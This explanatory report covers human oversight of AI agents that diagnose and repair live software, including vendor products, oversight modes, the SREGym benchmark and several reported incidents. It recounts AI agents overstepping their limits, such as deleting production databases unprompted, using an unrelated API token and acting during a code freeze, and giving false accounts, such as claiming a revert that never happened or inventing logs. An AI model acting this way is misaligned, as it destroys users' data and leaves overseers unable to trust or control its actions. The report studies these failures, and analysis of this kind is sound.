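# Human oversight of AI agents that diagnose and repair live software

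## How repair agents work in live software

A repair agent is an AI system that investigates failures in running software and can change the software or its settings to end them. Companies have long done some of this work with fixed scripts, which do the same thing every time a given condition holds. A repair agent instead uses a large language model to read the evidence of a particular failure and choose its next step. In an example from *Execute mitigations*, Microsoft's guide to its Azure SRE Agent, the same symptom can lead to a restart in one case and to extra computing capacity in another. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large services running.) By late 2026 several companies were selling agents that may take such steps before any person has looked at the problem. The scripts remain in use. In *AI in SRE*, a post on Google's practice, Malesevic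 and Heiser state as a principle that AI need not replace ordinary automation that already works well.

### Production and the people on call

Production is the live system that users depend on, such as a shop's checkout or a bank's payment service. Programmers test changes on separate test or staging copies, where mistakes don't affect users. Deployment puts a new version of the code into production.

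A live system's behavior depends on its configuration as well as its code. Configuration consists of settings that a program reads as it runs, such as how many requests per second it will accept. Engineers can change these settings without writing new code. A feature flag is a setting that switches one piece of code on or off. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives the example of a checkout whose developers have changed how it calculates tax. The AWS agent recommends putting the new calculation behind a flag and switching it on for internal test accounts first, then for 5% of production traffic. If the new calculation gives wrong results, an engineer can restore the old one by turning the flag off, without a new deployment.

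Monitoring programs continuously measure the live system and raise an alert when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The on-call engineer is the person whose turn it is to respond, at any hour, and a message that summons them is called a page. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, which describes how the AI company handles failures in the systems that build and test its own code, gives a sample rule that pages the on-call engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for longer than five minutes outside a known deployment window, and otherwise logs the event to a file.

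### Mitigations and patches

An engineer who responds to an alert has to end the harm to users first, and may not find the bug until days later. A mitigation is an action that ends the harm without necessarily removing the fault. Examples are restarts, traffic shifts, raised limits and rollbacks. A rollback returns a system to its state before a change. A patch is a code change meant to remove the fault. In one case AWS lists, a recent code change uses a database inefficiently, so the database starts to refuse requests and users wait. The agent may recommend rolling the change back. Users then recover, but someone still has to rewrite the inefficient code before the change can be released again.

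Mitigations and patches need different safeguards. Most mitigations come from a short list of operations that engineers already know, so a program can often predict their effects, and often they can be reversed. Their risk depends mainly on the circumstances. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues point out in *AI in SRE*, the white paper behind Google's post, that taking one group of machines out of service may be low-risk on a normal day and high-risk during a regional peak, when the other machines have little room for the extra traffic. A patch is new code that can do anything the program can do, including things nobody thought to test. But once a mitigation has ended the harm, there is time to test the patch and read it.

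That division is less clear in practice. AWS's list of immediate mitigations includes adding a validation check to the code that publishes messages, which is a patch by the definition above. Google's engineers expect rollbacks to become riskier as AI speeds up deployment, because undoing dozens of recent changes can remove someone else's security fix. They want AI to write and deploy small, targeted patches during the incident instead, which would remove the protection patches now get from being made under less time pressure.

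Where diagnosis and repair stay separate, one agent can hand over to another. AWS describes a pipeline in which the operations agent's finished mitigation plan goes into a queue, and a coding agent picks it up, edits the company's code and pushes the changes back.

Automated patching predates language-model agents. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, presented SapFix, a tool that wrote fixes for crashes in the company's Android app. SapFix worked on bugs that automated testing had caught before they reached production, so it was not a repair agent in the sense used here. It fixed some crashes by reverting the code that had introduced them. For others, it adapted templates drawn from engineers' past fixes or made small changes to the crashing statement until one worked. It tested its candidate fixes and then sent them to a human reviewer, and it could not deploy a fix without an engineer's approval.

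### One incident, step by step

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the working loop of AI Operator, Google's agent for answering production alerts. A hypothetical incident makes the loop easier to follow. It comes from *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that run networks and computer systems. A team makes a routine deployment, and one service then responds more slowly than its target allows.

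1. The alert fires. A separate Google system, which can read production but not change it, may first spend about two minutes attaching context, such as recent deployments and similar past incidents. Here it would attach the deployment.
2. AI Operator starts several investigations in parallel. One might read the slow service's logs while another inspects the jobs it depends on. Examples of how human experts handled similar incidents guide the search, and the agent can start sub-agents for deeper analysis.
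3. It forms hypotheses, tests them and proposes a cause, in this case the new version of the service.
4. It chooses a mitigation. Bilal and colleagues suggest switching off a feature flag or moving traffic elsewhere. AI Operator does not carry out the change directly. The request goes to an action gateway, a separate program through which all of the agent's changes must pass and which can refuse them.
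5. It waits for a set period, then checks the alert.
6. If the alert has cleared, the loop ends. If the trouble continues, the agent investigates again, now with the first attempt as part of the evidence, and forms a new plan.
7. If it cannot find the cause, or if the case lies outside its safe operating boundaries, it escalates, which means that it hands the incident to a person. It also posts its whole investigation to Google's incident page, so that the engineer does not have to start from nothing.

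The check in steps 5 and 6 is narrow. An alert measures a symptom, and it can clear because the mitigation worked or because traffic fell. Harm that no alert measures, such as a wrong tax figure on an invoice, would not keep the loop going.

Google lets AI Operator mitigate minor incidents by itself, but a human engineer must review and accept its suggestions for critical operations. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not publish the rule that separates the two, though they want agents to take over routine problems such as local capacity shortages and familiar, short-lived task failures. The gateway can also send a request back for approval when it detects unusual risk. According to the white paper, AI Operator has been used in thousands of incidents, but the paper gives no count of those it ended without human involvement.

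### What was on sale in late 2026

New Relic, which sells monitoring software, makes an agent that investigates failures in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The Autopilot Kubernetes Agent was in public preview in November 2026. According to DQ Channels, it runs more than 90 specialised detectors and writes repair code, which engineers then review and run.

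AWS lets its agent execute changes after approval. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that AWS made AWS Ops Agent, the successor to its DevOps Agent, generally available at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. The agent proposes an exact operation, the resource it would affect and the steps for undoing it, and AWS promises that "nothing runs until you approve". Pages added on 2 December, listed in AWS's *Document history*, cover running such a plan one stage at a time, stopping it and rolling it back. The ability to make changes dates from 25 August 2026, according to AWS's *What's new*, and is off until a customer turns it on.

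Customers of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent choose how much it can do by itself. In ReadOnly mode the agent never acts, in Review mode it proposes actions for a person to approve, and in Autonomous mode it acts without approval. Microsoft advises starting with Review and switching to Autonomous once the team is confident in the pattern. AWS has built a similar progression into Continuum, its service for security flaws in code, which opened to selected pilot customers in June 2026. The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security* reports that Continuum begins in a learning mode that requires human sign-off, and that teams can later let it apply defined fixes by itself.

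Some agents answer pages before any engineer does. Resolve AI, a San Francisco company, released one called Primary On-call on 19 November 2026. According to the announcement carried by Business News This Week, the agent takes each page, closes what it can, mitigates where the team's policies permit and escalates the rest. Before it takes over a type of alert, it spends a period recording the decisions it would have made while engineers stay on call as usual, and engineers grade those decisions. Resolve AI says the product handles up to 80% of paged alerts without a human, but it does not separate alerts that needed a repair from those that needed none, which are much easier to close.

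*How Modal uses Devin to investigate 80% of its incidents*, published by Cognition, describes how the cloud company Modal uses Cognition's coding agent, Devin, to investigate alerts. People read the thread to check whether the investigation holds up. Modal plans to send its noisiest alerts to Devin first so that Devin can pick out the false alarms. When the fix is clear, Devin can also open a pull request, a proposed code change for engineers to merge, according to Cognition. Another vendor, NeuBird AI, introduced a product at re:Invent that puts an agent in the role of incident commander, the person who directs everyone else during an outage. Stevens (2026) reports this in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, based on an interview with NeuBird's president.

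Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read and diagnose, but substantially less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or run the whole loop.

### Why companies take the person out

Vendors usually give speed as the first reason to use repair agents. An outage does harm from its first minute, and an engineer paged at night has to wake up, log in and work out what is wrong. AWS cites Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, which resolved one disruption in 28 minutes with the agent, compared with an estimated two hours without it. Google found in a controlled comparison that giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause cut the average time to mitigation by 10%.

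Google's engineers still chose and carried out the mitigation in that comparison, so the 10% came from faster diagnosis. Neither figure separately measures the time an approval takes. An engineer who is awake and has a finished diagnosis on the screen may need very few minutes to approve a fix. The speed argument for skipping approval is strongest at night and for failures that spread faster than anyone can answer a page.

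The other reason is the volume of code changes, which Google's engineers are planning for AI to quadruple. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that line-by-line review cannot keep up with four to ten times as much code, and that insisting on it tires reviewers, who then approve changes without reading them. Amazon already reports growth on that scale. Teams there that changed their working habits got code to customers four times as fast at the median, and dozens of teams at least ten times as fast as in 2025, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026). Amazon's speaker gave no further details of the study.

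More changes bring more failures to investigate, and AWS observes that operations teams are not growing to match. A New Relic survey, quoted in TMCnet's *New Relic Unveils Agent-to-Agent Integration with AWS DevOps Agent* (2026), suggests that reviewers are also missing problems. Of the leaders who answered, 94% rated AI-generated code as higher in quality at review, and 78% reported more incidents after deployment. New Relic sells tools for this problem. Incidents could also have risen because there is much more code, even if each change is no more likely to fail than before.

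When there are many patches to approve, human approval can become a formality. Metaview, a software company that uses Devin, writes in *How we cut engineering triage time by 80 with ai powered observability* that many of its bugs now get fixed with almost no human involvement "beyond clicking merge". A person approves each of those patches, but the approval doesn't show how much of the patch they read.

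### Before, during and after

Vendors often promise "human supervision", a phrase that covers very different jobs. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026), a report on Microsoft's Ignite conference that November, describes a security system called Perception, whose agents detect threats and carry out remedies under human supervision. Such supervision could mean that an engineer approves every remedy or looks at a dashboard occasionally.

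Approving an action before it runs is the only one of these jobs that can prevent the harm altogether. AWS Ops Agent requires approval for every change, and AI Operator requires it for critical operations. Approval takes time, and it protects users only to the extent that the approver understands the proposal.

When an agent is supervised during an action, it proceeds unless somebody steps in. AI Operator displays its reasoning in a central interface, where the on-call engineer can comment on each step or redirect the investigation. This can limit damage if someone is watching and the action is slow enough to interrupt. An engineer has time to stop a traffic shift that takes ten minutes, but a deletion may finish before the engineer has read about it.

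Engineers rely on records to review an agent's actions afterwards. Resolve AI records every investigation and decision so that engineers can see what the agent found and why it acted, and Google stores a trace of every AI Operator run. Engineers can use such a review to correct the agent's rules, and they may discover damage that is still going on, but the review comes too late to protect people who were using the software when the agent acted.

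At Anthropic, Claude applies the paging criteria and decides whether to wake the engineer or let an alert wait until morning. That decision changes nothing in production, so an approval rule written only for changes would not apply to it. If Claude is wrong, the engineer finds out from the file the next day, or from a colleague who noticed the failure first.

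## Reported incidents in which agents damaged live systems

In December 2025, AWS engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem in a live service without checking its steps, and the service was disrupted for 13 hours, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. Among the best-known public incidents, this one is the closest to a repair agent working unattended. In the others, a developer was using a coding agent for a different task, or an engineer followed an AI tool's advice. Those cases are still relevant to repair agents because most of the agents involved had write access to production, and several caused the damage with ordinary maintenance commands.

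### Kiro and an earlier outage at AWS

Kiro is a coding agent that AWS launched in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the incident, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers use to explore their AWS costs (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Nobody has published what the issue was.

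The employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, so Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it. Amazon said that engineer had broader permissions than expected. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the installed system and the resources it runs on. This is a common and sensible way to clear a fault on a test copy, but in production, customers have to wait until the new environment works.

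AWS engineers normally need a second person's approval before they change production systems, but the engineers involved in this incident did not require it. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro also asks for authorisation before taking any action, unless someone changes that default. Amazon did not explain why this check failed to stop the deletion. The engineer may have turned off the requests, or may have approved one without realising what the action would do.

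The damage was small by AWS's standards. In a statement published the day after the report, Amazon identified the service as AWS Cost Explorer and said that the disruption affected one of its 39 geographic regions and led to no customer inquiries. It did not dispute the 13-hour figure. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper mentions lost data or describes how engineers restored the service. By comparison, an unrelated AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

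Amazon and the employees disagree about the cause, though both accounts can be correct. Amazon calls it user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A person with that role could also have deleted the environment. But the role explains only why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it tried to, and Amazon does not discuss that decision in its statement.

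Less is known about the earlier outage. Three employees told the Financial Times that it involved Amazon Q Developer, the assistant AWS engineers had used before Kiro. No published account gives the task, the command, how long the outage lasted or how service was restored, so there is little to learn from it. Amazon's two replies are also hard to reconcile. It first told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. A day later it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The first reply makes it hard to believe that nothing happened, and perhaps the failure was in something only Amazon's own staff used.

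After the December incident, AWS added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon has not said whether a colleague must now review each change an agent makes or only the decision to grant access. Reviewing only the access decision would have caught the overbroad role, but Kiro could still have deleted an environment that its approved access covered.

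### Amazon's shop in March 2026

A separate series of failures hit Amazon's retail website a few months later. On 5 March 2026, shoppers began reporting problems around 2 p.m. Eastern time. Reports on the outage-tracking site Downdetector peaked at about 22,000 and had fallen below 650 by 8:16 p.m., according to Insurance Journal (2026). Customers could not check out, see product prices or open their account details. Amazon blamed a code deployment.

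It was one of four high-severity incidents in a single week, which Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss on 10 March. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, carried the Financial Times' account of the briefing note for that meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius (the share of users, data or machines that a faulty change could harm) and listed AI-assisted changes among the trend's characteristics. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

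Amazon replied on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the one it acknowledges, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon does not say what the engineer was trying to do or how the team recovered. It also does not say which of the outages this was, so it would be wrong to blame AI for the six-hour failure of 5 March.

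In this incident the tool only gave advice and a person made the change, which is far from unattended repair. The incident is still relevant because many companies rely on that arrangement to keep agents safe. An engineer who approves an agent's proposal may have no better information than the agent had, and if both rely on the same wiki page, the approval adds little protection.

It remains unclear what Amazon changed afterwards. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a copy of the Financial Times' report, describes a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, with a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. CNBC, whose reporting Roytburg summarises, saw documents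 in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon's denial and CNBC's report could both be true if Amazon tightened those deployments for all changes, whether or not they involved AI. The sign-off rule is still disputed, but Amazon itself announced the peer review at AWS.

### PocketOS

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the details come from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the mismatch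 by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a key to do this, so it searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. An API token is a string of characters that a program sends to a service to prove it has permission to act. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted the deletion of any volume in the account, including production volumes. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the database and the backups stored on the same volume were gone.

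Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to particular operations or environments and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited access. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, down to a single project and environment, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced one with too much access. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the agent as having been "granted" a token with full permissions, although by Crane's account nobody gave the agent that token.

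The accounts agree that a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, while the same deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. The agent used the API, which also required no confirmation. Crane had configured the project with explicit safety rules, and Cursor's own instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced these rules.

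Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

Accounts of the data loss differ mainly because some date from before the recovery. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, 26 April, and that both Crane and Cooper said it took Railway 30 minutes once the two were in contact.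 Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently. Crane confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, but only Railway has said that it recovered all of it, and neither company has published a count of records. The lasting harm was that small businesses had to work for roughly two days without three months of their records.

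Other customers might not have recovered their data as PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept separate off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure, and the API call had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS got its data back after Crane's post spread widely and the chief executive stepped in. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

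When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, the companies behind the agent. Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and the press called its answer a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text may not reflect any understanding of what happened.

The agent in the PocketOS incident behaved like a repair agent, although it wasn't one, since nobody had assigned it to production. It ran into a fault, chose a remedy and carried it out without asking anyone. The remedy affected the live system because the token it used gave access to production.

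### A course platform deleted with Claude Code

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. In early 2026 he lost the platform's production database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. The only detailed account is his own.

Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records existing resources in a state file. He had recently changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform began to create duplicates as if nothing existed. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to find and remove the duplicates.

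Grigorev then copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which also described the DataTalks.Club platform, which shared the same setup. When the agent proposed a Terraform command that destroys everything listed in the state file, he thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, which held 2.5 years of students' homework and projects, and its automatic backups.

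Claude Code could run Terraform with full rights over production. AWS's deletion protection, which blocks the deletion of a database until someone turns the setting off, was not on, and nobody read the list of resources that the command would remove. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, and the support staff found a backup that he could not see from his own account. He had the database back about a day after the deletion. He then turned on deletion protection and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

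An engineer was watching this time, and the agent stated its plan before acting. Supervision failed because the plan was reasonable for the duplicates and Grigorev did not know that the state file had changed. A repair agent told to clean up leftover resources after a failed deployment could make the same mistake, and if nobody were watching, there would be one less chance to stop it.

### Replit

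The oldest of the well-known cases dates from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent, which lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which cites the incident as one of the reasons for the research, the agent ran unauthorised commands during the freeze and deleted a live database.

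The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Replit gave the agent one database for both development and production, so a command meant for development could reach live data. The code freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. If Replit had enforced it in software, the command would have failed.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised for the deletion, said it should never have been possible and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

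The Replit incident is a weak parallel to unattended repair, because the agent was building an application rather than repairing a live service, and its user had told it to change nothing. The agent's false report about the rollback is still relevant to repair. In the Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club incidents, the first assessment of whether the data could be recovered was too pessimistic. At Replit, the agent made that assessment, and a user who trusted it might not have tried to recover the data.

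### What 547 reported failures have in common

We can't tell which failures are typical from a handful of famous incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report software problems. The reports came from the public pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. The researchers used votes from three language models to select the reports that looked relevant, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of these as safety failures. The study counted only harm that arose in ordinary use, excluding attacks and deliberate misuse.

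One report can fall into several categories. The most common was a violated instruction or constraint, in 221 reports, or 40%. Agents destroyed data, code or files without authorisation in 134 reports and got around access controls in 100. In 86 reports the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it also produced false evidence, such as an invented log. (The researchers call these categories deception and fabrication, but they use the words for what the agent wrote and make no claim about intent.)

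The researchers rated severity on a five-point scale. Nearly 60% of the 547 reported failures fell into the top two levels: 150 were critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 were high, meaning severe harm that people could repair with a lot of manual work. The critical rating covers a wide range of harm. In one critical case, an agent set up a $375-a-month database for a tiny amount of data, and nobody noticed for six months, when the bill had reached $2,400. The mistake lost money but did not cause an outage. Across all 547 reports, 170 involved lost data and 101 involved a security breach.

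More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, tasks that correspond roughly to a repair agent's patches and mitigations. Of the reported failures, 65.1% of those in bug fixing and 68.4% of those in setup and configuration were of high or critical severity. The share was below half for optimisation and documentation tasks.

According to one report, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code on Cloudflare's network. The developer told it to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the application would not start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the change, but it had not. It had also added a software library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare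 Workers. The agent pushed the code before the developer had verified it, production crashed, and the team needed an emergency rollback.

A developer was directing the work in this incident, so the repair was not unattended. It is still a clearer example of a failed patch than any of the famous cases, most of which involve deletions. A test run on Cloudflare's actual service would probably have caught the incompatible library. The false report of a revert is more worrying for a company that plans to let agents undo their own changes, because an engineer would have to check the live configuration to discover that the report was false.

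Another report resembles Amazon's trouble with its wiki, but describes a near miss. An agent relied on a project document that was eight days old, concluded that a login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild the system. Repair agents read operations teams' written procedures, which go out of date in the same way.

### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

The failure rate can't be calculated from these incidents because the total number of agent sessions and the number of unreported failures are unknown. The 547 confirmed failures make up 3.3% of the 16,586 reports, but that is a share of complaints, not of agent sessions. If the reports came from a million sessions, the rate of confirmed failures would be about one in 1,800 sessions. If they came from a hundred million, it would be about one in 180,000.

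Al Hasan and Biswas collected only failures, and they warn against reading their figures as the risk of any particular task. Bug fixing may lead the list because agents are unusually dangerous when they fix bugs, or because people mostly ask them to fix bugs. The severity figures avoid part of this problem, since they compare failures with other failures. But people are more likely to file a report when the damage is bad, and that tendency may also vary by task. Al Hasan and Biswas nevertheless conclude at one point that giving an agent the power to change code significantly increases the likelihood of a serious breakdown. That is plausible, but data on failures alone can't establish it.

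Claude Code accounts for a large part of the sample because it is popular and has an active public issue tracker. Companies that resolve incidents internally rarely file public reports, so large operations teams, the main customers for repair agents, are probably underrepresented. The monthly count of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 179 in December, but more people were using coding agents by then, so the increase does not show that the agents had become more dangerous.

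News reports are selected even more heavily. The PocketOS incident became famous because the company's founder wrote a vivid post that drew millions of views. The public learned about the Kiro incident only because employees talked to a newspaper two months later. Amazon had not heard from any customers about it, and it would probably otherwise have stayed in an internal document. Successful repairs get no such coverage outside vendors' advertising.

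Companies could learn more from their own records by comparing how often agents' production changes and engineers' changes of the same kind cause incidents. Without the engineers' rate, a company could not judge whether to use agents, even if it knew the agents' failure rate accurately. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which suggests that it has some way of comparing, but it published no figures.

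All the incidents described here also happened before 25 August 2026, when AWS first let its operations agent make changes. They involved general coding agents and assistants, mostly with their users' access, so they are weak evidence of how often a product built for repair fails behind an action gateway.

### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and several other organisations had outages in November 2026. The explanations given were technical faults and rushed upgrades, and Microsoft said that agents were not involved, so these outages do not belong with the incidents above.

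The list includes an outage only if someone with knowledge of the events has said that an agent's action or advice contributed to it. The company's use of AI is not enough. By late 2026, AI had written some of the code in a great many live systems, so AI-written code could have contributed to almost any software failure. That would be a code quality problem, which is a different risk from an agent changing production by itself, and counting every outage would hide how often the latter occurs.

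### The safeguard missing in each case

The table lists the safeguard whose absence mattered most, as far as the public accounts allow. Several incidents lacked more than one.

| Incident | Direct cause of the damage | Safeguard that was absent | How close to unattended repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Agent deleted a live database during a code freeze | Separate production database; a freeze enforced by software | Distant: the agent was building an application |
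| Amazon Q Developer, 2025 | Unpublished | Second person's approval, according to employees | Possibly close, but the details are missing |
| Cloudflare Workers patch, September 2025 | Agent pushed an incompatible patch and changed a forbidden file | Test on the real service; review before release | Fairly close: a production patch, directed by a developer |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Agent deleted an environment in order to recreate it | Second person's approval; narrower permissions | Closest: the agent was resolving a production issue without intervention |
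| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | Agent destroyed production along with duplicate resources | Deletion protection; a check of what the command would remove | Partial: a cleanup, with the owner watching |
| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool | Current documentation; a limit on how far one error could spread | Distant: a person made the change |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Agent deleted a production volume while working in staging | Limited token; delayed deletion through the API | Partial: an unrequested fix that reached production by mistake |

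## Measuring whether an agent diagnoses and repairs reliably

Nobody knows the total number of agent sessions from which the reported incidents came, so a company that wants a failure rate has to measure it by testing. It can break a test copy of a system on purpose and let the agent repair it. It can compare the agent's proposals with what engineers did in past incidents. Or it can have the agent record its decisions on live alerts while engineers stay in charge, as Resolve AI does before its agent takes over a type of alert.

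### Ninety faults in a live test cluster

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a public benchmark of 90 problems, released in May 2026. For each problem, the benchmark installs a working application, such as a hotel-booking service, on a live Kubernetes cluster, sends it simulated user traffic and injects one or more faults. The faults range from ordinary ones, such as a wrong network port in a configuration file, to deeper ones, such as a disk that returns read errors. The agent can read the system's measurements and logs and change the system by typing commands.

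The benchmark scores diagnosis and mitigation separately. The agent first submits a written diagnosis, and a language model compares it with the known fault by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent identified a healthy component as faulty. A diagnosis needs seven favourable answers to pass. The language model agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The agent then tries to end the failure without being told whether its diagnosis passed. When it signals that it has finished, a program checks whether the fault is gone and the system has recovered.

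Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times per problem, which made 270 runs. They then repeated all 270 with noise, meaning brief disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves. The table shows the results with noise in brackets. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Stratus is a research agent for operations work that can undo a failed attempt and try again.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Both in the same run |
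|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% (62.6%) | 75.6% (76.3%) | 60.7% (53.7%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% (59.3%) | 63.7% (61.9%) | 53.3% (45.9%) |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% (51.5%) | 78.5% (61.1%) | 54.8% (39.6%) |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% (38.1%) | 40.4% (41.9%) | 27.4% (26.7%) |

Diagnosis success ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and mitigation success from 40.4% to 78.5%. Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. Clark and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that every agent tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause and stop looking for others. In one problem, an online shop's frontend lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus blamed another component's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the system that records requests. Neither agent inspected the frontend in any run. In another problem, a service crashed because a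 database password was wrong. One agent mentioned the password several times as a possible cause but still blamed a lack of memory.

The agents did worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Clark and colleagues took 34 of the problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 13 involve kinds of failure that those benchmarks lack, such as failing hardware or several faults that sustain one another. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 both diagnosed the problem correctly and mitigated it successfully in 63.7% of runs on the older problems, but in only 17.9% on the new kinds. The share fell from 60.8% to 28.2% for Claude Code and from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex. When a disk had read errors, the agents blamed the application or its users, and none suggested the disk checks that engineers routinely run.

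Thirteen problems give only 39 runs per agent, so these figures are rough. With noise, Claude Code scored 52.0% on the older problems and 48.7% on the new kinds, which is barely a drop. The drop is more convincing for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 and for Codex, which did much worse on the new kinds in both conditions. Memorised answers probably don't explain the drop, because the agents did about as well on 43 new problems that resembled the older ones.

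The benchmark's applications are also small. The largest has about 40 services, while big internet companies run thousands. Clark and colleagues say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient evidence that an agent is safe to use in production.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

The separate scores show how often an agent ends a failure that it has misunderstood. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed 72.6% of runs correctly. It mitigated 83.6% of those, and 54.1% of the runs in which its diagnosis was wrong:

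- Correct diagnosis, then successful mitigation: 72.6% × 83.6% = 60.7% of all runs.
- Wrong diagnosis, then successful mitigation: 27.4% × 54.1% = 14.8% of all runs.

Without noise, Claude Code mitigated the failure in 75.5% of runs, but 14.8% of runs were mitigated after a wrong diagnosis, or about one in five of its successful mitigations. With noise, its mitigation rate hardly changed, but the share of successful mitigations that followed a wrong diagnosis rose to about 30%. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, without noise, that share was about 60%, although the agent still mitigated the failure in 74.4% of runs. A team that counted only successful mitigations would have missed both increases.

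Some of these repairs depended less on luck than it seems, because a diagnosis can fail for being incomplete and an agent can correct itself while it works on the repair. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 mitigation attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. The extra attempts only take time in a test cluster, but in production each one changes a system that people are using.

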